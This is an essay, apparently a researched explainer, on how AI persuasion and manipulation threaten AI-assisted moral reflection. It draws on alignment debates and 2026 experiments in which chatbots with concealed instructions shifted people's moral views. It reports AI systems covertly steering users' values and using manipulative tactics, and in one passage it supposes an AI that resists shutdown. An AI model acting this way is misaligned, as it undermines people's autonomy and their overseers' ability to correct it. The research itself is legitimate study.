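# AI persuasion and manipulation as a threat to AI-assisted human moral reflection

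## What does it mean to leave moral questions to people helped by AI, and where does persuasion come in?

AI-assisted moral reflection is the use of AI systems to help people work out what is right, or what they would want after careful thought. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, expect AI to take over much of the economy and shape the far future. They think no one yet knows which moral views it should act on, so they propose building AI systems that serve their users loyally and leaving the hardest moral questions for people to answer later with those systems' help.

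The worry about this proposal is that someone who spends years reflecting among persuasive AI systems may end up with the views that the best persuader wanted her to have. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who developed the proposal, did much to frame the dispute, as did Wei Dai, an independent researcher who has raised this worry for years, often in the comments under Christiano's essays.

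### Loyal AI and open moral questions

Christiano calls this loyalty intent alignment. On the podcast AXRP (2021) he defined it as the property that "your AI is trying to do what you want it to do". The person or organisation an AI acts for is its principal. The definition concerns only the AI's motives. If an assistant buys apples because he wrongly believes his employer prefers them to oranges, he is still trying to do what the employer wants, and Christiano would call an AI in that position aligned. He treats moral and psychological errors the same way. The definition also doesn't require the principal to have decent values, so an intent-aligned AI that works for a swindler helps with swindles.

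He kept the definition this narrow on purpose. He thought that getting a machine to try to help was an urgent technical problem, while finding out what is good was a different sort of problem that could mostly wait.

Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described how the waiting might work in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), a report mainly about getting AI systems to reveal what they know. During the deferral period, while basic moral questions stay open, the AI keeps its principal safe and does the basic things that present-day morality recommends. It also gathers flexible influence, meaning money and other resources that will be useful whatever the principal later decides. The AI doesn't need to guess the final answer to do this, because it can already predict that people will be unhappy to find themselves powerless, whatever they conclude in a hundred years.

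The paper also sketches how a person could steer a future she does not yet understand. She can judge tomorrow but not the far future, so the AI describes possible versions of her a day from now (one who has eaten, say, and one who missed a meal), and she picks the one she would rather trust with the next choice. That version picks a successor, and so on through a long line of versions, each of whom should understand a little more than the last. The AI then acts as it predicts the final version would like.

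This works only if the people in the line are basically reasonable, which the paper states as an assumption. Small errors at each step could add up. The paper's answer is that life without AI already carries the same risk, since everyone makes choices today that affect who they will be tomorrow. But a conviction that someone else planted is passed down the line as easily as one reached through reflection. In the paper's example, a brilliant marketer picks a ten-second advertisement because it will eventually turn the viewer into an enthusiast for paperclips. Five years later she devotes herself to making them. She finds nothing wrong when she looks back over her thinking, and an AI that takes her mature judgment as its guide had no reason to warn her.

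Other writers divide the work between people and machines differently. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a "long reflection" for humanity in his book *The Precipice*. In the discussion under Dai's July 2026 essay *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he explained that he had pictured it happening before anyone builds superintelligence, ideally over thousands of years. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, wants nearly the reverse, with most high-stakes decisions going to AI systems that weigh moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. Christiano's plan falls in between and is more exposed to persuasion than either, because it has humans making the final decisions when very capable AI is already everywhere.

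### Alice, Bob and the limits of separation

Christiano saw intent alignment as a step towards keeping deliberation separate from competition, a larger goal he set out in 2021. Deliberation means thinking and talking to find out what is true or right, or what one wants on reflection. Competition is the struggle for money, power and followers, and it goes on while people deliberate. It pushes them to become whatever wins, and to adopt ideologies because they spread well. Christiano wanted the result of people's thinking not to depend on who happened to be ahead.

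Suppose Alice and Bob disagree about what to do with the world. They could call a truce until they have talked it through, but a real truce would have to stop a lot of economic growth as well as war, since any investment might give one of them an edge later. They could fight first and think afterwards, but years of fighting would change them both and so affect their thinking. With aligned AI, Alice's AI could earn money and keep her safe while she thinks, and Bob's could do the same for him. Eventually the AIs would be so much better at this that neither Alice nor Bob could add anything by helping, so both could think at their own pace. Once Alice knew what she wanted, she would tell her AI how to use the influence it had built up.

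Christiano imagines the thinking as rather ordinary. People would go on living recognisable lives, arguing, raising children and gradually adjusting their norms, and they would hold off on using the more disorienting technology until they felt ready for it.

Alice and Bob need to talk because they have conflicting wishes to reconcile, each knows things the other does not, and a view can look weak until someone who takes it seriously argues for it. Christiano thinks that contact with other people also helps to keep us sane. But in any of these conversations, either of them can choose which facts to mention, mislead without quite lying, or play on the other's fears. Each also has a motive to become smarter faster than the other, which disrupts the unhurried pace and may tempt them to rely on AI they have no good reason to trust. In larger communities, people can also exploit group norms.

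Persuasion is therefore part of both deliberation and competition, and separating the two cannot put all of it on one side. Christiano conceded this. He did not think intent alignment addresses the problem, and he was not sure a clean answer exists. He offered some possibilities, such as having Alice and Bob split up and reconvene much later, but expected it all to be messy.

Making AIs loyal to their users does not prevent persuasion. If Alice wants Bob to change his mind, an AI that does what Alice wants will try to change Bob's mind. Loyalty also gives others a motive to persuade Bob, since his AI follows his wishes and anyone who changes those wishes can redirect his AI.

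### What counts as manipulation

Christiano's difficulty would shrink if Alice and Bob could allow honest persuasion and forbid dishonest persuasion. Persuasion in the broad sense is any attempt to change what someone believes or values, by good means or bad. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) defines it as influencing someone through their thinking or decision-making, in a way they could in principle resist, which rules out plain force. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses a person's judgement in a way she would reject if she understood it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes it as influencing a person's decisions by deliberately circumventing or weakening their capacity to reason. A manipulator might exploit a bias or misrepresent the facts.

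Many cases are clearly manipulation, such as a forged study, or clearly not, such as a sound proof. The standard hard case is the selective use of true facts, which Jones and Bergen give as an example of where there may be no bright line. Imagine that Bob's AI sends Alice ten accurate findings with their sources and leaves out the ten that point the other way. Alice can check every item, and nothing in the message plays on her fears. Judged by its facts and evidence, the message is rational persuasion, but it leaves her with a distorted picture, which looks like misrepresentation.

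One test for manipulation, which Jones and Bergen take from Daniel Susser and colleagues, is how the person sees her change of mind afterwards. Someone who was persuaded by reasons she can inspect understands the change and stands by it, while someone who was manipulated feels tricked. Alice's reaction would probably depend on whether she took Bob's AI for an advocate or a neutral adviser, so the same ten findings could count as persuasion or manipulation. Even Alice's own AI has to choose what to mention, because no speaker can mention everything.

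Akbulut and colleagues faced the same difficulty when designing their studies. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, they compared people who talked to an AI model with a hidden goal against a control group who read information cards. The cards also favoured one side, so the studies measured what the conversation added beyond one-sided selection. They called their measure of success "persuasive efficacy" and avoided the word "manipulative", because they could not tell from a changed belief which kind of influence had changed it.

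They also distinguish two kinds of harm. The process of manipulation is harmful even when it fails, because it disrespects the person's ability to decide for herself. The outcome is harmful if she ends up believing or doing something against her own interests. In finance or health, an observer can often tell whether the outcome was bad. Basic moral questions have no agreed answers to check against, so a person's view has to be judged largely by how she reached it. Unclear standards for acceptable influence therefore matter more for moral questions than for financial or medical ones.

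In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu try to do without the line between persuasion and manipulation. They start from the idea that successful manipulation is rare. Nearly all the advertisements that the paperclip enthusiast might have seen would not have persuaded her, so a conclusion that depends on one particular advertisement is suspect, even if nobody can explain how it persuaded her. They also give a counterexample. Ordinary air is exceptional among possible atmospheres, and if people slowly lost their minds in most of the others, sanity would be the suspect result under the same rule. They suggest fixing this by preferring conditions close to those that humans are adapted to, and they regard the idea as a best guess that needs much more work.

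Writers also disagree about whether persuasion requires intent. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) defines AI persuasion simply as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, because this can happen when nobody planned it. One of its examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who in 2022 came to believe that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, though Google had no wish to convince him.

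### Wei Dai's two problems

Dai had described both the unplanned and the planned danger before Christiano wrote about Alice and Bob, and Christiano credited Dai with inspiring most of what he wrote about persuasion.

The unplanned danger comes from a person's own AI. Machine-learning systems are prone to adversarial examples, which are inputs found or altered to make the system fail badly. They also tend to go wrong on inputs unlike their training data. Dai sees no reason to think human values are more robust. They make sense within a limited range of circumstances, and an AI that sincerely tries to help may take its user outside that range. It might give her so much power so quickly that her moral development cannot keep up, or invent pleasures that part of her cannot resist. Its search for what she likes best could in effect be a search for inputs on which her judgement fails. If she asks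 it for moral arguments, it may produce some that are wrong but extremely convincing. The AI would still meet Christiano's definition of alignment, since it is trying to do what she wants.

The deliberate threat comes from other people's AI systems. When many AI systems serve many principals, each principal has a reason to use AI to shift other people's values in a direction that suits him, even if they lose more than he gains. This doesn't require any AI to make a mistake. Alice could shut out all contact, including with other humans, since any of them might be passing on an AI's words, but she would lose much of what her moral development depends on.

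In *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025), Dai still listed AI manipulating humans, intentionally or not, among the problems he was trying to get more people to understand. In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he put more of the blame on people, who are easily led astray by flattery or plausible-sounding philosophy, and he doubted that aligned AI that sincerely helps them think would be enough. Ord replied that he was sympathetic but more hopeful, because humanity has made moral progress over three thousand years, often in very difficult circumstances. Christiano accepts that some inputs make people behave badly and that manipulating values is much easier than deliberating well. He disagrees with Dai mainly about how much this puts at risk.

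### An example: how much do animals matter?

Suppose Alice has left open the question of how much animals matter. The answer could have large consequences. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay on Bentham's Bulldog's blog, argues for AI-assisted reflection by imagining that humanity had settled space a few hundred years ago and taken slavery along. If it did so today, it might take factory farming and the suffering of wild animals. The resources her AI has gathered give Alice a small say in such decisions, and she wants to get the answer right.

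She begins with her own AI, which summarises the research on pain in fish and explains the main philosophical positions. She enjoys tidy arguments and loses patience with messy ones, so over the months the AI adjusts to her reactions and brings her more tidy ones, though nobody planned this.

Meanwhile, a poultry company's AI sends Alice accurate figures on how much better farms now treat their hens. An animal-rights group's AI sends her a clip from inside a slaughterhouse, which it chose from thousands as the one most likely to upset a person with her history. Bob has no opinion about animals, but he wants Alice's support in a land dispute. His AI has calculated that people who care about wildlife tend to take his side, so a friendly correspondent starts recommending books to her.

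After a year, Alice believes that animals matter far more than she used to think. The film may have bypassed her judgement, or it may have shown her something she had spent her life avoiding, as a good moral argument should. Bob's books may be excellent. She can ask her AI to block this sort of influence in future, but it would need a rule for distinguishing the film from the figures and the books, and in each case somebody chose true material with her in mind.

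## Why would anyone attack a person's values instead of their AI?

Bob's AI sent Alice those books because Bob wanted her support in a land dispute. He could have gone after her money or her AI instead, but in Christiano's plan that probably wouldn't work, because her AI is about as good as his at earning money and keeping its owner safe, and it can find any strategy his can. Christiano described the general form of this argument in 2019 as the strategy-stealing assumption. He also listed ways it could fail, two of which involve persuasion.

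### The strategy-stealing assumption

Imagine that people control 99% of the world's resources and have AI that does what they want. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips controls the other 1%. Its one apparent advantage is that its goal is already settled, while the people are still working out theirs.

Christiano thinks this matters less than it seems. Nearly any plan for filling the universe with paperclips starts with getting money, computers and factories, and an aligned AI gathers the same flexible influence while the people it serves are still deciding what they want. According to the assumption, for any strategy the paperclip AI uses to shape the far future, people with similar resources have a matching strategy that wins them about as much flexible influence. If the paperclip AI makes a fortune in shares, an aligned AI can do the same for the people it serves. They should therefore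 still hold about 99% of the influence when they make up their minds.

The name comes from game theory, where a player "steals" a strategy by using one that her opponent could have used. She doesn't have to copy his moves, which would often be too late, as in a duel where he has already fired. The aligned AI searches for good plans the way its rival does and should find equally good ones.

The 99% figure comes from a theorem that alignment researcher Jessica Taylor proved in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In the game, *n* players each choose an action and then divide a prize of fixed size. Their shares depend on everyone's actions and on some unknown fact about the world, and the rules treat all players alike. For any whole number *k* above 1, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can expect at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the prize, whatever the unknown fact turns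 out to be.

The proof is short when just one of a hundred players is a rival. Each of the other ninety-nine picks an action at random, using the same probabilities as the rival. Since the rules are the same for everyone, each player, including the rival, gets a hundredth of the total on average. Against a larger minority, the majority splits into groups of the minority's size, and each group does what the minority does. The groups don't need to coordinate with one another.

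The theorem applies only if the majority knows how the minority chooses its actions. In real life, a good move also depends on a player's circumstances, and Taylor saw no obvious way to translate one party's plan into another's circumstances. The theorem also assumes that the prize has a fixed size, so it doesn't cover a rival who threatens to destroy part of the prize. It doesn't guarantee a minority any share, and in some games a majority can take nearly the whole prize.

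Coalition membership is also fixed, so the game has no move for persuasion, which turns members of the majority into members of the minority.

Christiano didn't think the assumption was strictly true, but he thought it was close enough to the truth to plan around. He listed eleven ways it could fail and considered a failure to align AI the most important.

### Changing what Paul wants

Christiano used himself as the example of the first failure that involves persuasion. If his AI's goal is "whatever Paul wants", an enemy who cannot beat the AI can try to change Paul's mind instead. If she succeeds, the AI remains perfectly loyal to him and uses everything it has gathered to pursue what he now wants, so she doesn't need to outspend the AI or break into it.

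He called this "persuasion as fragility" and compared it with a more physical fragility. An AI that takes its goals from a living person has to keep that person alive, so an enemy can gain an advantage by threatening to release a plague. The paperclip AI has neither weakness, because its goal doesn't depend on anyone who could fall ill or be persuaded to change their mind.

The gains could be large. Say the 99% is spread evenly over many people, and the rival with 1% wins over one in ten of them. Its side now controls 10.9% of the world's resources without having won any contest over money or territory. The rival may not need to change anyone's deepest values. Christiano was particularly concerned that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. If the transfer is irreversible, even a brief lapse in judgment could do lasting harm.

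He replied that people can defend themselves by talking only in tightly controlled settings that keep the risk of manipulation low. But he doubted that they would be willing to do this. People may be fairly happy to keep a physical distance from anything frightening, he wrote, but they would lose much more by cutting themselves off from other people.

The extreme version of physical protection shows why. Christiano thought that people could, as a last resort, go into cold storage and have their AIs revive them once the danger had passed, though most would hate to live in a world where this was necessary. Storage would protect Paul from arguments as well as plagues, but it would also stop him from thinking, and the AI was keeping him safe so that he could work out what he wanted. A controlled setting involves a milder form of this trade-off between safety and reflection.

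### Doctrines that spread more easily than others

The other failure, asymmetric persuasion, does not require an AI that takes orders from Paul. Some values may be easier to talk people into than others, whatever their merits. Christiano suggests one could imagine that people might be converted more easily to a simple ideology, such as "maximise the complexity of the universe", than to a subtle and complicated set of values, but he does not claim that simple doctrines do spread better.

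Suppose two camps have equal money and equally good AI, and each talks to a thousand undecided people. The camp with a simple doctrine wins over three hundred, and the camp with subtle values wins over a hundred. The doctrine made the difference, and it is the one part of the campaign the second camp can't copy without preaching something it doesn't believe. If the camps were competing for money, an aligned AI could copy its rival's method and still pursue its own goals, but here the method works because of the doctrine it is meant to spread.

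Christiano considered this more important than the fragility of "whatever Paul wants", because it matters even before anyone has powerful AI. He credited Dai with drawing attention to it.

One objection is that people have always picked up values from persuasive people around them, and few of us regret how that turned out. Christiano partly sympathizes. He isn't especially troubled that a sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had little hope of seeing them carried out. His own values came from many generations giving way to the next, and he thinks later generations may be wiser than his. Some of the persuasion that formed his views was probably of a kind he wouldn't endorse, so he is also inclined to be tolerant of people whose views are changed by later arguments.

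But he would not conclude that a person's new goal was probably fine if a machine had searched through possible arguments by brute force until it found one that made her want to maximise complexity. I think he is right, because the machine keeps whatever argument works on her and might have found one for the opposite conclusion just as easily.

Christiano also pointed out that a large majority doesn't have to copy a minority's strategy if it can stop the minority from using it. That works well against a plague but less well against persuasion, because the majority has to agree that the persuasion is harmful, and the members who have already been persuaded will think it did them good.

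### Who can afford to stop listening

Dai added that some people can defend themselves much more easily than others. A man who is certain that the universe exists for the glory of his god sees no need for further moral development. He can tell his AI to block every outside message that might change his values, and lose nothing he cares about. Dai can't do the same, because he is unsure of his values and wants to hear whatever might correct them. He admitted that he might be willing to manipulate someone with badly mistaken values, especially someone who was trying to manipulate him. But that person's AI could block his attempts, while he would remain vulnerable to theirs.

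Alice is in Dai's position because she hasn't settled her question about animals. A rancher who settled it long ago can have his AI throw away every film, figure and book anyone sends him.

Over time, this difference could matter more than the strength of any particular doctrine. Suppose that each year 2% of the people who are still undecided become certain of something and tell their AIs to block all challenges to it. If none of them ever reverses that instruction, about half of the original group will be blocking challenges after thirty-five years. They need not all have adopted the same view, or a simple one. Assuming that nobody reverses the instruction is probably too gloomy, but the share will still grow as long as more people start blocking challenges than stop.

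Christiano's plan may also reduce the practical disadvantages of a closed mind. A community that reasons badly normally makes practical mistakes too, and falls behind others. If capable AI systems run its affairs, it can keep its wealth however badly it reasons. Christiano acknowledged this and found it a little frightening, but he still favoured separating deliberation from competition.

The AI systems might bargain instead of fighting over people's minds, or even merge into a single system that pursues a compromise between their principals. Dai expected the terms of such a merger to reflect how strong each side was beforehand, which would by default put people with complicated values and open questions at a disadvantage.

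### Would an AI that follows considered values be safer?

One way to protect Paul would be to have his AI serve what he would want after careful thought, whatever he wants today. In the discussion of his 2019 essay, Christiano explained that by "preferences" he usually meant the ones a person would hold on reflection.

An AI that asks what its user would think after a year of calm discussion would stop some attacks. If a stranger spends a weekend persuading Paul to sign away his fortune, the AI has good reason to delay the transfer. Slower persuasion is harder to deal with, because the AI has to decide which later version of Paul to defer to.

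*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this choice mathematically. In the model, a person's state of mind determines the reward function that scores the AI's actions, and those actions can change the person's state of mind. In one example, a man doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would love them if he became a believer. The first exposure scores −100 by his original standards, and each later one scores +100 by his new standards. An AI that maximizes his total satisfaction, scoring each step by the standards he holds at the time, will convert him if it has at least three steps.

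They compared eight ways of choosing whose preferences the AI should serve and found flaws in all eight. They studied influence by a person's own AI, but the same choice affects what an outsider can gain. The last column of the table, which covers six of the eight, applies their model to influence by outsiders.

| Whose preferences the AI serves | Problem that Carroll and colleagues found | What an outside persuader could gain |
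|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The AI may turn them into someone easier to please | Control as soon as they change their mind |
| The person at the end | The AI may use any influence they end up approving of | Control, if the new view lasts |
| The person at the start | The AI locks in early views, including mistaken ones | Lasting control, but only by getting there first |
| The person as they would have become without the AI | The AI cannot help them improve on that path | Whatever persuasion would have achieved if they had no AI |
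| One "correct" version of the person | Someone has to decide which version is correct | Control over the AI, by influencing that decision |
| Every version they could become, all of whom must agree | The AI may be unable to do anything | A veto, through the version who believes the persuader |

An AI that follows considered values belongs in the fifth row. Carroll and colleagues put coherent extrapolated volition in that row. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it in 2004 as a design for an AI that acts on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Changing the real Paul's mind no longer automatically gives an outsider control of such an AI. But the AI has to predict Paul's reflection correctly, and Dai warned that it might learn the wrong way to reflect or start from a mistaken picture of his mind. If a persuader reached Paul before the AI formed that picture, the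 picture will include the planted conviction.

The living Paul may object. Suppose that after five years he tells his AI he has changed his mind about what matters. If the AI overrules him, it may be ignoring something he has learned, but if it gives way, anyone who can persuade him can once again redirect the AI.

Dai made a version of this point about the off switch. An AI that believes Paul would, on reflection, want it to keep running might resist when he tries to turn it off. Christiano replied that people may want to guard against mistakes by requiring AI systems to always accept correction, even in cases where people would not prefer this on reflection. This is a sensible precaution against an AI that has misjudged Paul, but it also returns the final decision to Paul, whom the enemy was trying to persuade.

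There may not be a finished set of considered values for the AI to discover. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) draws on decades of psychology suggesting that people partly construct their preferences as they choose. People like a medical treatment better when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent. Making a choice can also change what a person prefers afterwards, most often when the original preference was weak or uncertain. Alice's views about animals are weak or uncertain in this way, so the questions her AI asks to learn what she would conclude may already be influencing her conclusion.

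Kanwal and Tran therefore want to govern how AI changes people's values over time, by limiting manipulation and requiring that people endorse the changes on reflection. But the paperclip enthusiast did endorse her new values on reflection, so that requirement alone would not have protected her. Limiting manipulation also requires a way to recognise it.

To tell whether Paul has learned something or been misled, an AI needs some account of what good moral thinking is. Developing one is part of metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it makes progress. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai suggests that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy. He thinks that could take several decades or more, judging by the pace of work on the foundations of ethics and mathematics.

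## How far can AI systems already change people's moral views?

Christiano and Dai were mostly arguing about AI systems far more capable than the ones they could test. In April 2026, two research groups reported experiments with ordinary chatbots. Both found that people's moral judgements moved in the direction the chatbot leaned and still differed from their starting point two weeks later. The shifts were mostly modest, and one of the experiments probably overstates how well they lasted.

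### Five-minute talks about small wrongs

For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and showed them eight everyday wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly and a teacher hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. Participants had 13 seconds to rate each act from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), then rated how much punishment it deserved. They rated the same act again after a five-minute chat, and 47 of them did so again 14 to 16 days later.

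For four of the eight acts, participants chatted with a bot secretly instructed to shift their rating. The bot argued for leniency if the participant had answered above 5 and for strictness if they had answered below 5. For the other four acts, a bot built on the same language model discussed a neutral topic, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

Among the people who came back, the ratings that the bot tried to lower fell from 7.48 to 6.98 out of nine straight after the chat and were at 6.81 two weeks later. Only 26 people had ratings that it tried to raise, and those rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Average ratings hardly changed after the neutral chats. Cohen's *d* divides a change by the typical spread of scores, and a value of 0.8 is conventionally considered large. The immediate shift of half a point towards leniency had a *d* of 0.83, and the shift of a point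 and a quarter towards strictness had a *d* of 1.58. These values are high partly because each group's starting ratings were all on one side of the scale and so were close together.

The AI did this by raising points that a fair-minded friend might raise. Its instructions suggested citing situational pressure and reversible consequences to encourage leniency, and foreseeable harm and the duties of a role to encourage strictness. It had to present these points as questions and never reveal which way it was pushing. This is close to the hard case of Bob's ten accurate findings, but with a concealed aim.

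The study's design makes it hard to tell how much of the change came from persuasion. The bot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and people who make a snap judgement may well moderate it after five minutes' thought, whoever they talk to. A balanced discussion of the same act would have been a better control than a chat about pets.

The two-week result has a related weakness. Extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle when people answer a second time (regression to the mean). Teng and colleagues checked for this by splitting the ratings from the neutral rounds at 5 as well. Those ratings had not drifted by the end of the chat, so regression doesn't explain the immediate effect. But over the next two weeks, the neutral-round ratings that had started above 5 fell too, while the ratings the bot had lowered stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues took this as a sign of lasting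 persuasion. But the two sets of ratings were drawing closer together, so some of the leniency at follow-up would probably have appeared without any persuasion. They also describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, although their tests found no significant difference between the immediate and later ratings.

Views about punishment moved much less. They shifted slightly overall right after the chat, but that shift was gone by the follow-up, so people could come to think an act less wrong without wanting a lighter penalty for it.

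Teng and colleagues say that participants remained unaware of the attempt to influence them. Their evidence is that people found the persuading bot and the neutral bot about equally likeable and convincing. But the researchers didn't ask whether anyone had felt steered, and a participant could notice the attempt and still enjoy the conversation.

### Chatbots that argue from a moral theory

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger design, in which two chatbots argued about the same cases from opposing principles. Both ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. One reasoned from deontology, the view that morality consists in following certain rules, such as never intentionally sacrificing an innocent person. The other reasoned from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall.

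In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots, assigned at random, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

Lyu and colleagues scored people's utilitarian and deontological leanings separately, whereas a simple count of answers would treat every gain for one theory as a loss for the other. In half the dilemmas, a harmful act brings a large benefit, so the theories disagree about it. In the other half, the benefit is too small to justify the harm, and both theories reject the act. *I* is the share of acts a person rejects when the theories disagree, and *C* is the share she rejects when they agree. Her utilitarian score, *U* = *C* − *I*, measures how much the size of the benefit matters to her. Her deontological score, *D* = *I* / (1 − *U*), measures how readily she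 rejects harm when the size of the benefit doesn't decide her answer. Someone who rejects 90% of acts when the theories agree and 60% when they disagree has a *U* of 0.3 and a *D* of about 0.86.

Each chatbot raised the score for its own theory and left the other roughly unchanged. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian score (Cohen's *d*). Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. The first had shrunk by about two-fifths and the second by a quarter, though Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight. The experiment had no group without AI, but the comparison between the two groups is still sound because participants were assigned to chatbots at random and all faced the same dilemmas.

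Since the dilemmas were the same each time, some people may simply have remembered what they concluded. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, partly tested whether the change extended beyond those dilemmas. Compared with a group who judged the dilemmas without AI, people who talked to the deontological chatbot scored higher on deontology (*d* = 0.77) and lower on utilitarianism (*d* = −0.75), while those who talked to the utilitarian chatbot scored higher on utilitarianism (*d* = 0.67). Everyone then gave their views on eleven proposed policies that the chatbots had not been set up to discuss, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination and government surveillance.

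Lyu and colleagues estimated that the deontological chatbot strengthened people's attachment to rules, which made them less willing to vote for each of the eleven policies, a list that cut across party lines. They suggest that people who care more about not doing wrong are warier of approving anything that might be wrong, and so favour leaving things as they are. They found no such effect for the utilitarian chatbot. The estimate assumes that the change in moral outlook caused the change in policy views. They measured both in one session, so nobody knows whether the effect on policy views lasted. Their main results also don't show whether participants noticed that their chatbot kept arguing from the same principle.

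Some shifts fade much faster. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) found that chatbots instructed not to take sides still changed which values people put first, but the change had almost disappeared by the next task.

### Trying to manipulate and succeeding at it

Neither moral experiment shows whether a chatbot that uses manipulative tactics more often changes more minds. Akbulut and colleagues examined this in their studies for Google DeepMind by measuring a model's propensity separately from its efficacy. Propensity is how often the model uses manipulative tactics, and efficacy is how often people end up adopting the belief or taking the action it promoted.

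In one version of the studies, the researchers told the model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, to pursue its hidden goal with manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it only the goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told it not to deceive anyone. Another AI model then searched the conversations about public policy for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, and blaming another group. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of responses when the model had manipulative instructions and in 8.8% when it didn't. These figures are rough because the AI judge, though it did well on clear examples, matched human labels only 57% of the time on a set of harder ones.

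The table compares both versions with the control group's information cards. The numbers are odds ratios, so 2 means the odds of the outcome were twice as high as with the cards.

| Topic and instructions | Switched to the model's side | Signed a petition or asked for expert advice | Committed money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy, told to manipulate | 2.10 | 1.34 | no clear difference |
| Public policy, given only the goal | 1.83 | 1.25 | no clear difference |
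| Finance, told to manipulate | 3.44 | no clear difference | 1.52 |
| Finance, given only the goal | 3.05 | no clear difference | 1.38 |
| Health, told to manipulate | 1.42 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Health, given only the goal | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference |

On public policy, the model used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when instructed to, but it did not persuade significantly more people. Without those instructions, it still persuaded 46% of the people who initially disagreed with the position it argued for, compared with 31% for the cards. Some tactics may have backfired. People changed their minds less often in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more often when the model disparaged a group or cast doubt on their other sources of information. These are only correlations, and a model may appeal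 to fear when it is already failing to persuade someone.

If this holds for moral questions, banning underhand tactics would leave most of the persuasion in place. Bob's AI could fully comply with the ban and still change Alice's mind about as often.

The models changed people's behaviour less than their beliefs. In the policy studies, 39% of those who talked to the model that was given only a goal signed a petition, compared with 34% of those who read the cards, and neither version clearly increased donations. A change in attitude also poorly predicts what people will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared fifteen combinations of AI model and conversation type, and found no correlation between how much each one changed attitudes and how much it changed behaviour.

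Akbulut and colleagues' results varied so much by topic that nobody should assume they apply to moral views, which the researchers did not set out to test. Participants in India also differed from those in Britain and the United States on almost every measure.

### Reasons to expect resistance

In her 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion*, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes gave an evolutionary reason to doubt that people are easy to manipulate. Our ancestors benefited from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so after many generations there should be few easy tricks left for getting a stranger to act against their own interests. Barnes added that political canvassing seems to have small effects and that only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democrat from 2011 to 2017. She also noted that MKUltra, the CIA's mind-control programme, had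 little success, though she suspected that the agency ran it badly.

The history of professional manipulation gives further reason for doubt. In 1957 a market researcher claimed that messages flashed too briefly to notice had increased Coca-Cola sales at a cinema, but he later admitted making it up. Asking for something small before something large, a well-known sales technique, explains only 2 or 3% of the variation in whether people comply. AI systems mostly use the same methods as human persuaders, but more persistently and on more people at once. That may be enough to shift the average across a large group, but an attacker can't rely on it to make a particular person do a particular thing.

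The 2026 results weaken parts of this case, including the idea that moral views are too deeply held for a short conversation to change. Participants in Lyu and colleagues' study still leaned toward the chatbot's position two weeks after a single session with it.

People's usual defences against persuasion may not work well against AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which everyone talked to an AI but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in disputing it. The topics were light, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and people may argue more about things they care about. But if arguing back helps protect people from persuasion, an AI may face less of this resistance than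 a human stranger would. People also can't rely on false claims being less convincing. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent advantage for the truth when AI argued for or against conspiracy theories.

Barnes's claim was narrower, and most of it still holds. She was writing about important changes in what people do after brief contact with someone they don't trust. The volunteers in the two moral experiments had no particular reason to distrust a chatbot that researchers had given them, and nothing important depended on their answers.

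There is also little sign so far that AI persuasion has large effects outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*) looked for such effects and found no evidence of them. Simon (2026, *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*) also thinks real-world influence may be harder to achieve.

The best evidence for this view comes from Kalla (2026). *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots. One chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, it had shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted another group's opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 points. Kalla concludes that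 experiments which assign people to such conversations probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to have one.

That is reassuring about people who seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot, but less so about Alice, who keeps asking her AI about a moral question she hasn't settled because she wants an answer. She brings the subject up herself, so her conversations may be more like the single open one than the eight weeks of hints.

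### From a rating to a way of life

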